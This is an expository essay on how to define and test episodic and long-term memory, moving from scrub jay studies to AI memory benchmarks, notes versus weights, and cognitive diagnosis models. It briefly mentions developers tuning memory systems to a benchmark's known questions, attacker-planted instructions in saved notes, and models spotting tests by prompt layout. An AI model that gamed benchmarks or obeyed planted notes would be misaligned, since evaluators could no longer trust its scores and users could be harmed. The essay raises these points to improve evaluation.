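The second group rules out the explanation that jays just forget larvae faster than peanuts, because those birds would then have switched to peanuts too. The birds also couldn't go by how familiar the tray seemed, since they had always used it four hours earlier. But the samples were tiny. The researchers excluded three of the eight birds in the first group because they hadn't stored both foods, so 80% means four birds out of five. However, *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025), a separate study, replicated the earlier findings.

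*Can animals recall the past and plan for the future?* (Clayton, Bussey and Dickinson, 2003) sets out three criteria for *episodic-like memory*. The content criterion requires an animal to recall what happened, where and when, from one specific experience. The structure criterion requires these three elements to form a single record, so that any one of them brings back the others. The flexibility criterion requires the animal to be able to use the record in ways that weren't fixed when it was formed.

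Structure has the clearest consequence for scoring. If a jay's memory worked as a chain, a place would remind it of a food, and the food would remind it of a time. A jay that hid larvae on the left on Monday and on the right on Friday couldn't then tell which side held the fresh ones, because the left side would remind it of larvae, and larvae would remind it of both days. It would fail even though it knew all the places, foods and times involved. In a later experiment, jays did distinguish between stores of the same food that they had hidden in different places at different times.

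The same problem can arise in a chatbot. Suppose a user mentions on Monday that her son has a dental appointment, and on Thursday that her daughter has one. A system that stored the people, subjects and days in three separate lists could recall every item correctly, but it would have to guess which child she had mentioned on Monday, and would be right half the time. It would score 100 on each of the three elements, and so would a system that stored which person, subject and day went together. No rule for combining these scores can distinguish the two systems, so an evaluator has to test the connections directly.

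The jays met the criterion of flexibility in another experiment. They hid peanuts and larvae in one tray, then found in a different tray that larvae rotted sooner than they had expected. When they got the first tray back, they searched for the peanuts instead of the larvae. They had combined a new fact with an older record. An AI assistant might do something similar if it read that a flight was cancelled and remembered which colleague had booked it.

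Few researchers have tested all three criteria. According to Davies and Clayton, later studies of other birds, rodents, primates, dogs and cuttlefish mostly looked at content, so there is little evidence about structure or flexibility. Finding food doesn't show that an animal meets even the content criterion. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* reports that chimpanzees failed the memory task but still found rewards by associating them with locations.

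Davies and Clayton also describe a weakness in any test that the animal expects. A jay that expects to search the tray later could plan its search while hiding the food, then follow the plan without recalling the event. Researchers can avoid this by asking an unexpected question about a detail that seemed unimportant at the time. The same objection applies to AI memory systems that save only what looks important, because developers who know what kinds of question a benchmark contains can have the system save exactly the details those questions ask about.

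### Whether remembering must include re-experiencing

Tulving first defined episodic memory by the information it contains, but later came to regard conscious re-experiencing as essential. Suddendorf and Busby explain why in *Mental time travel in animals?* (2003). People can know what happened, where and when without remembering the event, as everyone does with their own birth. They can also remember an event without knowing where or when it happened. One of the authors vividly recalls meeting someone, but is unsure whether it was in the Philippines in the early 1990s or in Indonesia in the late 1980s.

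They therefore suggested calling the jays' ability "www-memory", for what, where and when. They also argued that hiding food might change a bird in a way that later directs its search, without the bird representing the past. In their view, the bird may know where the good food is without knowing how it knows.

Clayton and her colleagues chose behavioural criteria because there is no agreed sign of conscious experience in animals that can't speak. If episodic memory requires such experience, nobody can show that a jay has it. Suddendorf and Busby replied that evidence is possible in principle, for example from an animal that acts out past events, but that nobody had found any.

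Research on humans hasn't resolved the matter. Davies and Clayton report that people seem to use conscious recollection in some episodic-like tasks but fail others altogether, and that those who do well on one kind of test don't necessarily do well on another. *Adults' Performance in an Episodic-Like Memory Task* likewise mentions studies that found no relation between different tests of episodic memory, which casts doubt on whether the tests measure the same thing.

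When scoring AI, it is sensible to leave re-experiencing off the list and to say so. A model's statement that it vividly remembers a conversation is poor evidence of re-experiencing, because models learn from a great deal of text in which people say such things. Under the all-components rule, including a component that nobody can test would also prevent any system from getting a positive verdict. An evaluator who leaves out re-experiencing can still claim to have measured episodic-like memory, which is enough for most practical purposes. For example, a hospital that wants an assistant to remember which patient reported which symptom doesn't need to know whether the assistant relives the consultation.

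### Five properties at once

*Episodic Memory is the Missing Piece for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Pink, Wu et al., 2025) defines episodic memory for AI by five properties, which don't include re-experiencing the event. The system must keep the memory no matter how much text it processes afterwards (long-term storage), be able to answer questions about it and reason with it (explicit reasoning), and acquire it from a single exposure (single-shot learning). The memory's content must be specific to one occurrence and include context such as when, where and why the event took place.

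They compare episodic memory with procedural, semantic and working memory.

| Kind of memory | Long-term | Explicit | Single-shot | Instance-specific | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Procedural | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Semantic | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Working | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Episodic memory is the only kind with all five components, so this definition needs the all-components rule. An any-component rule would count every kind of memory in the table as episodic. Averaging would score working memory at four out of five and semantic memory at two, even though working memory isn't long-term.

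This is consistent with what Wearing's case suggests, because the two rules apply at different levels. Episodic memory is one kind of long-term memory, and a system might need all five properties to have it. But a system without it could still have another kind of long-term memory. An evaluator could apply both rules by crediting a system with long-term memory if it has semantic, procedural or episodic memory, and with episodic memory only if it has all five properties.

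The table is less convincing as an argument for having five properties. Its last three columns are identical, so any one of them would separate the four kinds of memory as well as all three do. Long-term storage and single-shot learning would be enough to identify episodic memory. Some entries are also debatable. For example, a person who hears once that a colleague has moved to Porto can remember the fact long after forgetting how they learned it, which looks like single-shot semantic memory.

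A better reason to treat the properties separately is that an AI method can have one without another. In *context distillation*, developers train a model to retain abilities it previously had only with certain text in its prompt. Pink and colleagues credit this method with instance-specific content, but not with single-shot learning or context. They give retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a database and adds the results to its prompt, full credit for long-term storage and explicit reasoning. They are unsure about its single-shot learning and instance-specific content, and give it no credit for context. None of the methods they compare has all five properties.

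These are judgements about types of method, not test results, and they aren't always consistent. For example, *knowledge editing*, a way of changing individual facts inside a trained model, is listed in the comparison as lacking single-shot learning, but according to the text such methods learn from a single instance. To apply the definition, someone would first have to write a test for each property. Pink and colleagues call for new benchmarks, including tests of recall, after long delays, of when, where and how events happened.

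### Three benchmarks, three lists

LongMemEval, by Wu and colleagues (2025), has 500 questions about chat histories between a user and an assistant. MemoryAgentBench, by Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), feeds long texts to a system in instalments. EMemBench, by Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), has a system play a computer game and then answer questions about what it did. The three benchmarks divide memory as follows, though some of the matches between their categories are approximate.

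| What the system has to do | LongMemEval | MemoryAgentBench | EMemBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a single piece of information | information extraction | accurate retrieval | single-hop |
| Combine several pieces | multi-session reasoning | part of accurate retrieval | multi-hop |
| Put events in order or date them | temporal reasoning | none | temporal |
| Replace outdated information | knowledge updates | conflict resolution | none |
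| Recognise that there is no answer | abstention | none | adversarial |
| Learn a task from examples | none | test-time learning | none |
| Understand a long text as a whole | none | long-range understanding | none |
| Find a pattern in past events | none | none | induction |
| Remember where things were | none | none | spatial |
| Work out causes and consequences | none | none | logical |

All three include finding and combining information, but otherwise they differ a good deal. Only MemoryAgentBench includes anything like Squire's skills, such as learning from labelled examples how to sort bank customers' queries into categories. The comparison of benchmarks by Li, Zhu and colleagues has no column for this ability. It also puts conflicting information and unanswerable questions under one heading, although a system might easily be good at handling one and bad at handling the other.

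EMemBench is right to omit updating, which is a component of semantic memory rather than episodic memory, to use Tulving's distinction. Updating is needed because facts can go out of date. If a user moves from Lisbon to Porto, for example, the assistant should replace her address. But it remains true that in March she said she lived in Lisbon, so an episodic system has to keep that record. The system that Shu and colleagues built keeps contradictory entries for this reason.

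EMemBench also comes closest to Tulving's idea of a personal past. LongMemEval gives every system a history that somebody else prepared, rather than a record of the system's own interactions. A component's label can also suggest more than its test items require. Shu and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that most LongMemEval tasks only require a system to retrieve the right passage, although the benchmark's list of components includes reasoning across several sessions.

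### Does saying "I don't know" count as memory?

In EMemBench, a program records everything that happens in a game and uses the record to produce about 80 questions with known answers. An example is what the system did four steps before it first slept. The system answers from its own memory. In the simplest setup, the model has the game log in its context. Li, Zhu and colleagues compared this with three add-on memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and A-MEM. These are the results for GPT-5.1 on text games, in per cent.

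| | Log in context | Mem0 | LangMem | A-MEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 76.7 | 43.4 | 42.7 | 51.4 |
| Multi-hop | 35.7 | 8.7 | 33.0 | 34.6 |
| Induction | 30.7 | 23.0 | 34.2 | 21.0 |
| Spatial | 34.5 | 13.5 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Temporal | 54.1 | 53.5 | 70.1 | 62.7 |
| Logical | 57.6 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 63.2 |
| Adversarial | 46.9 | 92.1 | 87.9 | 73.5 |
| Overall | 49.7 | 36.3 | 48.8 | 49.9 |

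Three of the overall scores are within about a point of each other, and the standard deviation between repeated runs of GPT-5.1 was 3.6 points, so these scores don't show that any of the three is better. Scores by question type differ widely. LangMem is more than 30 points behind the plain log on single facts and on logical questions, but 16 points ahead on temporal ones.

Mem0 is worst on four of the seven abilities and best on adversarial questions, which are about things that never happened. For example, a system that never found a diamond might be asked when it first found one. The right response is that there is no answer, so a system that remembered nothing and always gave that response would presumably get full marks on these questions. If they were included as a component, a rule that requires success on only one component would credit that system with episodic memory.

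Leaving out the adversarial questions changes the order. On a plain average of all seven abilities, A-MEM comes first with 50.3, followed by LangMem (48.5), the log in context (48.0) and Mem0 (36.1). Without the adversarial questions, the log in context comes first with 48.2, followed by A-MEM (46.5), LangMem (41.9) and Mem0 (26.8). This shows that the choice of components can decide the ranking, separately from the rule for combining them. The gaps at the top are small, so the scores aren't good evidence that the plain log is best.

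Such questions should stay in the test, because an assistant that invents a diamond has a real fault. But refusals are informative only if the test also measures recall. An evaluator could ask about equal numbers of real and invented events and give credit for telling them apart. A system that always refused would then score no better than one that never did.

### Memory or reasoning?

Several components in these lists involve reasoning as well as remembering. Shu and colleagues distinguish *episodic recollection* (reconstructing an event with its time, place and participants) from *episodic reasoning* (working across several events, such as counting them or putting them in order). Their system, REMem, beat earlier memory systems by 3.4 percentage points on recollection and 13.4 on reasoning.

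A useful check is to give a model the information it would otherwise have to retrieve and see what errors remain. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, Shu and colleagues gave a model exactly the messages that contained the answers, and it scored 81.0. One version of REMem, which had to find the messages itself, scored 77.5. Perfect retrieval would therefore have raised its score by only about 3.5 points, and most of its errors probably had other causes, such as faulty reasoning or scoring.

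If a system has a complete and accessible record but can't count the events in it, the problem is with its counting, and its memory lacks nothing by the previous section's test for components. This is compatible with the property that Pink and colleagues call explicit reasoning, if that property requires only that the record be available for reasoning, not that the system reason well. Induction and logical questions are therefore doubtful components of memory, though they're useful for testing what a system can do with its memory.

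Temporal questions are harder to classify, because an event's time is part of an episodic record but comparing two times is reasoning. The effect of add-on memory on these questions may also depend more on the model than on the benchmark. Li, Zhu and colleagues report that add-on memory raises temporal scores by 16.7 to 34.9 points on LoCoMo but lowers them by 7.1 to 13.9 points on EMemBench, and they conclude that the two benchmarks measure different aspects of memory. However, those losses all come from one model, Qwen3-32B. With GPT-5.1 and Qwen2.5-32B, LangMem and A-MEM both improved temporal scores on EMemBench.

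The human results are a reason not to treat any of these scores as a measure of whether a system has episodic memory. Eleven people played the text games and answered questions about them, first from memory and then with the log in front of them. They got 23.2% right from memory and 65.6% with the log. The best AI result on text games was 51.9%, from A-MEM with Qwen3-32B. A pass mark of 50% would therefore credit that system with episodic memory but not the eleven people. Li, Zhu and colleagues accept that some questions, such as the exact contents of an inventory at a given step, are beyond ordinary human memory by design, so people can fail them and still remember the game.

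## Deciding whether long context and external notes count as memory

An assistant that reads an address on Monday and repeats it on Friday may have stored it in any of several ways. Evaluators disagree about which of these count as memory, and their choice can determine whether a system scores zero.

### How a system can seem to remember

A language model's *weights* are the numbers that its developers adjust during training, and they store what the model learns. In most products, they don't change after release. The weights may therefore encode the capital of Portugal but nothing about the person who talked to the model yesterday.

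A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. The window normally holds the current conversation, and software can also add earlier conversations to it. Developers measure its size in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word in English.

*Saved notes* are short texts that the model or a separate program writes during one conversation, and the software adds them to the prompts of later ones. *Document search* is the retrieval-augmented generation described in the previous section, and the documents it searches can include every past conversation.

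Developers can also keep training a model after release. This takes fewer computing resources if they train only a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights unchanged.

| Mechanism | What persists | For how long | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | knowledge and skills from training | until the developer replaces the model | everything that happens after training |
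| Context window | the exact text | until the session ends or the text no longer fits | whatever the software cuts to make room |
| Saved notes | whatever seemed worth writing down | until someone deletes or overwrites them | details that the notes leave out |
| Document search | whole documents | as long as the store exists | in practice, any passage the search misses |
| Later weight updates | changes in how the model responds | until further training alters them | often the exact wording, and sometimes older knowledge |

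Notes and search add text to the model's context window without changing the model, so it still answers using only its weights and its context. *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes a variant in which a personal assistant saves a *KV cache* for each session, which is the set of intermediate results a model computes while reading. The model can reuse these results instead of reading the text again.

A long context window can hold months of chat history. The smaller version of LongMemEval, the benchmark of chat histories described in the previous section, has about 115,000 tokens over 30 to 50 sessions, according to *KV-LTM*, and the larger has about 1.5 million over 500. At the larger version's average of about 3,000 tokens a session, a window of one million tokens would hold about 333 sessions, or more than three months at three sessions a day. A model with such a window could take the smaller test without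 a long-term store, because the whole history fits in the prompt.

### Twenty points for long-term memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a strict view of what counts as memory. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Drawing on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, it divides general intelligence into ten domains worth ten points each, and a system's AGI score is the sum. Two of the domains concern long-term memory.

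| Domain | Part | Points | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Associative | 4 | put the right name to a new face | 0 | 0 |
| Storage | Meaningful | 3 | give the gist of a new story | 0 | 0 |
| Storage | Verbatim | 3 | repeat a phone number | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | Fluency | 6 | list uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Retrieval | Avoiding hallucination | 4 | say that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa | 0 | 0 |

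(A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact.)

The paper's appendix gives example tests. A tester might introduce several fictional people, each with a job and a hobby, and ask after 48 hours' worth of other experiences which of them is the botanist. For a list of 10 to 20 words, the system must name at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it names must be right. One of the four associative points is for applying a user's preferences and corrections without a reminder. In one example, a user says she now weighs 160 pounds instead of 155 and her height is the same. After a week's worth of experiences, the tester asks for her body mass index, and the answer is correct only if the system uses the new weight.

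Every storage test has to take place in a new session, so that the system can't answer from working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues class the context window as working memory. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) instead compares it to the paper a person uses to do a long sum, so researchers disagree about what the window corresponds to in people.

A model with fixed weights carries nothing into a new session unless other software saves and reloads the information. Without such software, it can score above zero on storage only through lucky guesses, however well it reasons. The testing rules require evaluators to turn off external tools, with internet search given as the example. Evaluators must decide for themselves whether an assistant's own saved notes count as an external tool, and that decision can change the score by up to ten points.

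The retrieval domain mostly tests what a model learned in training. Fluency has six parts worth a point each, and a system earns each point by doing at least as well as a typical well-educated adult, usually within 60 seconds. A system earns the four points for avoiding hallucination if it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, without searching the internet. Unlike the two stages of remembering in the previous section, the two domains test different material, so a system can do well on retrieval while storing nothing new. GPT-5's four points for retrieval therefore don't show that it can remember anything about a user.

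### Are long context and search only workarounds?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe long context and document search as "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. Long context makes up for missing storage, but they say it takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. How soon it fails depends on the task. Ordinary chat would take months to fill a million tokens at the rate above, while an agent that reads large amounts of code might do so in a day.

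They think document search hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably get at what is in its weights, and it has no lasting store of its own experience. They suggest that a real memory might be a module, such as a LoRA adapter, that keeps adjusting the weights. But they also describe the missing memory as a persistent, updatable store for private interactions, and a file of notes fits that description fairly well. It seems wrong to rule notes out just because they are text.

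A better argument against relying on notes is that keeping facts is different from learning from them. *Continual Learning*, a blog post about the paper, makes this distinction and gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. A log would solve that problem, but a robot with a perfect log might still never learn that the fern by the radiator dries out first. This supports testing learning as a separate component, as Squire's division between declarative and non-declarative memory also suggests, but it doesn't justify scoring the robot's recall of its watering as zero.

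### The case for testing the whole system

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends that evaluators test a system as a whole, including its built-in tools, for three reasons. First, companies often don't disclose how their systems work, and the parts may be hard to separate. Second, a test of the model alone doesn't represent what people will use. Third, the human brain is also made of interconnected modules, so having parts is not unique to AI.

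They also take no position on how an AI system's memory should work. They point out that "short-term" and "long-term" memory describe mechanisms of the human brain that may not be relevant to AI, and they would rather measure how well a system keeps track of information over time. By that standard, it doesn't matter whether the system found an address in a long context or in a file of notes.

The argument for scoring the system people will use is strong if the score is meant to predict how a product will behave. Separating the parts of that system is less difficult with saved notes, since an evaluator can often empty the file or switch the feature off.

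Burnell and colleagues concede that counting external notes as memory has a serious drawback, because the ability we attribute to a model then depends on the *harness*, the software around it. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. A developer could raise a product's memory score just by rewriting the code that saves notes. That is fine for a buyer choosing between products, but misleading for a researcher who wants to know whether the model has improved.

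Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up a historical event online, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues offer no general solution and say that each test needs separate thought. For long-term memory, a workable rule is to count only information that comes from the system's own earlier sessions. Notes on last week's conversation would count, but a web page or uploaded document that the system has never read would not.

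Even if external notes count as memory, using them is a different task from remembering unaided. The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that external memory replaces recall with recognising and retrieving the right record. A system can still fail to use the right note after finding it.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers debated a version of this question long before chatbots could keep notes. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind.

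1. If something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking. For example, players of the computer game Tetris can rotate a falling block in the mind, which takes about a second, or press a button, which takes about 0.3 seconds. They use the button partly to find out whether the block will fit.
2. Inga hears about an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed this even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her.
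3. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum and walks to 53rd Street. The notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.
4. The remaining differences are superficial. Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga could suffer brain damage. Looking things up is slower, but someone with an unusually slow memory still has beliefs.
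5. So Otto already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is part of his mind.

"The Extended Mind" doesn't count every notebook as part of its owner's memory. It counts the one used by Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information in it, and automatically accepts what he finds. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, though the paper presents this condition as less certain.

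An assistant whose software puts its notes into every prompt does well on access. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) nevertheless uses speed to separate memory from tools: a store that responds in about 100 microseconds can be part of an agent's working memory, but a networked store that takes about 110 milliseconds is an external tool. This is hard to reconcile with the original argument, since Otto needs much longer than 110 milliseconds to find a page in his notebook.

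Automatic acceptance is more of a problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that people shouldn't automatically accept what a language model tells them, so someone who uses one well is consulting it, not extending her mind. The same problem arises between a model and its notes, because a model that accepted every note would use an old address or follow an instruction that an attacker had planted. It would be more sensible for the model to trust its notes by default and check them when it had reason to doubt them, which is closer to how people treat their own memories.

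Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reject the whole approach. They joke that by this reasoning, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is connected to a mathematician. Otto's close connection with his notebook doesn't make it part of his mind, just as a nerve's connection to the muscle it controls doesn't make it part of the muscle. They argue that whether something counts as cognition depends on the kind of process involved. Cognitive processes involve representations whose meaning, unlike that of the words in a notebook, doesn't come from social convention. These processes also work in particular ways, which psychologists describe in laws of memory and perception. The evidence suggests that such processes occur only in the brain.

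Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* that nobody believes the notebook itself thinks. A single neuron in a monkey's brain doesn't think either, but it is still part of a system that does. He argued that something becomes part of such a system by being connected to it in the right way.

The reply deals with the pencil, but not with the claim that brains and notebooks work differently. A text file, for instance, doesn't fade with time, so an evaluator can't assume that a test designed around human forgetting will measure the same thing in an AI system with notes. Developers can imitate forgetting, however. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called MemoryBank in which neglected memories fade along a curve taken from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus.

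The condition about meaning is harder to apply to AI. It might exclude the model's weights as well as its notes, since the model learned from words whose meanings are conventional. It would then give no reason to call one memory and not the other. Evaluators don't have to settle this dispute before they run a test, because it is about what to call the results. They can measure the system both with its notes and without them.

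### One assistant under each view

Suppose that on Monday a user tells her assistant her address. When it writes a date with the month first, she tells it to put the day first. On Tuesday, in a new session, the assistant uses its saved notes to give the address correctly, but then drafts an invitation that has the month first in the date.

| View | Address | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
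| Hendrycks and colleagues, notes off | fails | fails | 0 of 2 points |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, notes on | passes | fails | at most 1 of 2 points |
| Burnell and colleagues | passes | fails | one strength and one weakness of the whole system |
| Clark and Chalmers | probably remembered | doubtful | notes are part of the memory only if the system relies on them |
| Adams and Aizawa | successful use of a tool | failed use of a tool | notes are not part of the memory |

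The two points are for recalling a short sequence exactly and for applying a user's preferences. One correct address wouldn't earn a whole point, and the appendix examples use delays of 48 hours and a week, so the table is based on the assumption that the same pattern holds over more items and longer delays.

The effect of counting the notes depends on how the evaluator combines the two results. If the evaluator requires both abilities, the assistant fails with or without its notes. If one ability is enough, it passes with them and fails without them. If the evaluator averages the two results, the notes raise the score from 0 to 50%.

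The failed correction needs a further test because it could have several causes. Burnell and colleagues distinguish failing to learn something from learning it and later forgetting it. They also list *prospective memory*, which is remembering to do something when the occasion arises. The evaluator could check the notes and then ask the assistant how the user wants dates written. If the notes don't include this preference, the developer should change what the assistant saves. If they do and the assistant answers correctly, it had the information but didn't apply it.

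This also affects whether the notes count as part of the assistant's memory in Clark and Chalmers's sense. They say information is less clearly part of someone's beliefs if the person often acts without consulting it. *The Library Theorem* (2026) treats a model with indexed files as a single cognitive system, but says this works only if the system consults the files. So if an assistant often ignores its notes, they count less clearly as its memory, even if it can recite them on request.

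### Memory features in 2026

Adding a memory system makes a large difference on tests of recall. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that memory systems' published LongMemEval scores range from 68% to 85%, depending on the provider, the model and the version of the test. A model with no access to the history could do little except decline to answer. But the test only requires a system to recall facts stated in the conversation when asked for them directly. The assistant above could do well on such a test and still get the date wrong in every invitation.

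High recall doesn't require an elaborate system. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) reports that simple file operations scored 74% on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, and matched or beat sophisticated memory systems. The paper suggests that LoCoMo can't distinguish trivial from intelligent memory. Alternatively, plain files may be good enough for questions of this kind.

Some newer benchmarks test whether systems use what they have stored. *Momento* (2026) gives agents tasks in which earlier sessions should affect what they do. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) introduces Memora, which requires answers that combine several sessions and avoid outdated information. The paper tests GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-32B directly on the conversation histories, along with six memory agents that store and retrieve information from the same conversations. This design allows a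 comparison between long context and external storage.

*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) comes closer to testing products as people use them. It includes the built-in memory of three agents, Claude Code, OpenClaw and Hermes, and covers both personal information and procedures. In these agents, the model that does the task also retrieves and maintains the memories, so *Continual Learning*'s claim that models have no structured control over external memory is out of date for at least some products. Programs check whether the agent took the required steps and produced the right result, and another model judges its use of personal information. Such a check would catch the wrong date in the invitation.

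The researchers allow the separate memory methods at most 4,096 tokens of retrieved memory in the prompt, but let the three agent products keep their own ways of storing and retrieving. Differences in scores between the two groups might therefore come partly from how much text each system could see.

None of these benchmarks uses the ten-point storage scale, so their results can't show what GPT-5, which scored zero on that scale, would score with a memory feature switched on. An evaluator could find out by running every storage item twice, once with the notes the product had saved and once with an empty file.

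## Testing components separately and together

Once evaluators have decided what counts as the system, they have to write the test items. To score each component separately, they need items that systems with the component get right and systems without it get wrong. An item can fail to do this because it also requires an ability the evaluators didn't list, or because a shortcut lets a system answer correctly without the component.

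### Isolating one component

Tests often require a particular answer format without listing formatting among the skills they measure. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Capabilities Fail to Compose*, asked audio models spoken maths questions and told them to put the answer between particular tags. On one set of tasks, MiniCPM-o got 26% right when a program accepted only correctly tagged answers, and 93% right when another language model looked for the answer anywhere in the output. An evaluator who used only the strict program would have mistaken a formatting problem for poor maths ability.

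When a test of one component also requires another skill, evaluators can make that skill's part of the task trivially easy, supply what the system would otherwise have to work out, or score only the cases in which the system got that part right. Li and colleagues use the third method in AwarenessBench. In their meta-monitoring items, they ask a model to solve a problem and list the conditions it used, then score the list only if the solution is correct, so that poor maths doesn't count as poor self-monitoring. However, this means each model is scored on a different set of problems, and a weak model mostly on easy ones, which may inflate its score.

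Shortcuts are harder to notice because they produce right answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is supposed to recall the year and then the host. But it has probably read many texts that mention both Johansson and the United States, so it could answer from that association, or it could guess the United States because that is a common answer. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

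*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes the stricter method of training models on invented facts, so that they can't have memorised the combined answer. Models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

In tests of situational awareness, a model can use the layout of the prompt as a shortcut. Suppose every evaluation prompt in a set has four lettered options and no customer's prompt does. A model could then get full marks for stage judgement by looking for the letters. This is legitimate, since lettered options are evidence of a test, but the same model might miss a test that looks like an ordinary request. An evaluator can check for this by writing both evaluation prompts and customer-style prompts with and without the options.

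### Items that need every skill and items that need any one

Educational testers use formulas to relate a person's skills to their chance of answering a test item correctly. The two simplest are DINA (Junker and Sijtsma, 2001) and DINO (Templin and Henson, 2006). *Learning Latent and Hierarchical Structures in Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2021) explains that the last letters stand for "and" and "or". A DINA item requires every skill on its list, while a DINO item requires any one of them.

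For each listed skill, let α be 1 if the test-taker has it and 0 if she doesn't. The formulas first work out η, which is 1 if she has what the item needs and 0 otherwise:

- DINA: η = α₁ × α₂ × … × αₖ
- DINO: η = 1 − (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αₖ)

Even a skilled person sometimes makes a mistake, and an unskilled one sometimes guesses right. The *slip* parameter, s, is the chance of a wrong answer when η is 1, and the *guess* parameter, g, is the chance of a right answer when η is 0. In the form that *Using JAGS for Bayesian Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling* (2017) gives, the chance of a right answer under either model is:

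- P = g + (1 − s − g) × η

Suppose a user gave an assistant one address in March and another in June. In the test item, the assistant must choose where to send a parcel from those two addresses and two invented ones. The item tests two skills, recalling facts and replacing outdated information, and the assistant has only the first. Let g be 0.25 and s be 0.10. Under DINA, η = 1 × 0 = 0, so the assistant has a 25% chance of answering correctly. Under DINO, η = 1 − (0 × 1) = 1, so its chance is 0.25 + 0.65 = 90%.

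DINA is closer to the truth here, because an assistant that can't tell which address is current doesn't know where to send the parcel. But DINA gives that assistant the same 25% chance of success whether it remembers both addresses or neither, although remembering both would let it rule out the invented ones and be right half the time. A more general model, G-DINA, allows for this by letting the chance of success depend on which skills a person has. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), a study of a physics test, uses it because DINA is too restrictive.

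DINO suits items that people can answer the same way for different reasons. *On the Identifiability of Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) gives the example of psychiatric questions, where a patient may say yes because of any of several disorders. An evaluator might write such an item by accident, for example by asking which day the user has physiotherapy this week. The assistant could answer correctly by recalling either the conversation in which the user booked the appointment or the fact that the user always goes on Thursdays, so a right answer doesn't show which kind of memory it used.

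The two parameters also correspond to the two faults in items. If many systems that have the skill still fail an item, the item probably also requires something else. If systems that lack the skill pass more often than chance would allow, the item probably has a shortcut. An evaluator can estimate how often systems pass a memory item without using memory by running the item with an empty notes file.

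DINA and DINO describe what an item requires, which can differ from what the construct requires. The parcel item needs two skills, but an evaluator may decide that a system with only one of them has long-term memory. Another evaluator may require every component for the construct but test each one with items that need only that component.

### Knowing both steps but not the answer

A system can pass every component test and still be unable to use the components together. Press and colleagues (2022) asked models in the GPT-3 family two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. The models often failed a question even though they could answer each step alone, which Press and colleagues called the *compositionality gap*.

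To measure the gap, researchers take the questions for which a model gets both steps right and count how often it gets the combined question wrong. If a model can identify who wrote each of 100 books and the year each writer was born, but gives the right birth year for only 60 when it sees just the title, its gap is 40%.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the test with newer models and a wider range of tasks. These are their results on four tasks, with 100 examples of each.

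| Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights | 72% to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion weights | 74% to 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1 | 41% and 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% and 18% |

The gap shrinks as models get larger, but not indefinitely. Llama 3 did no better with 405 billion weights than with 70 billion. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, had smaller gaps. Khandelwal and Pavlick warn that because o4-mini is proprietary, nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly what caused its improvement.

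A right answer to a combined question doesn't prove that the model combined separate facts. When one Llama 3 model gave the birth year of a film's director, researchers usually found no trace of the director's name in its internal calculations. In those cases, the model may have gone straight from the film to the year. This matters if an evaluator wants to predict how the model will handle a film and a director it has never seen mentioned together.

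In 2026, small models still did much worse on combined questions than on the separate steps. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights and 20 two-step questions. Each model answered at least 19 of the 20 correctly when tested on either step alone, but only 11 to 14 when the steps were combined. When they failed, they typically gave the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

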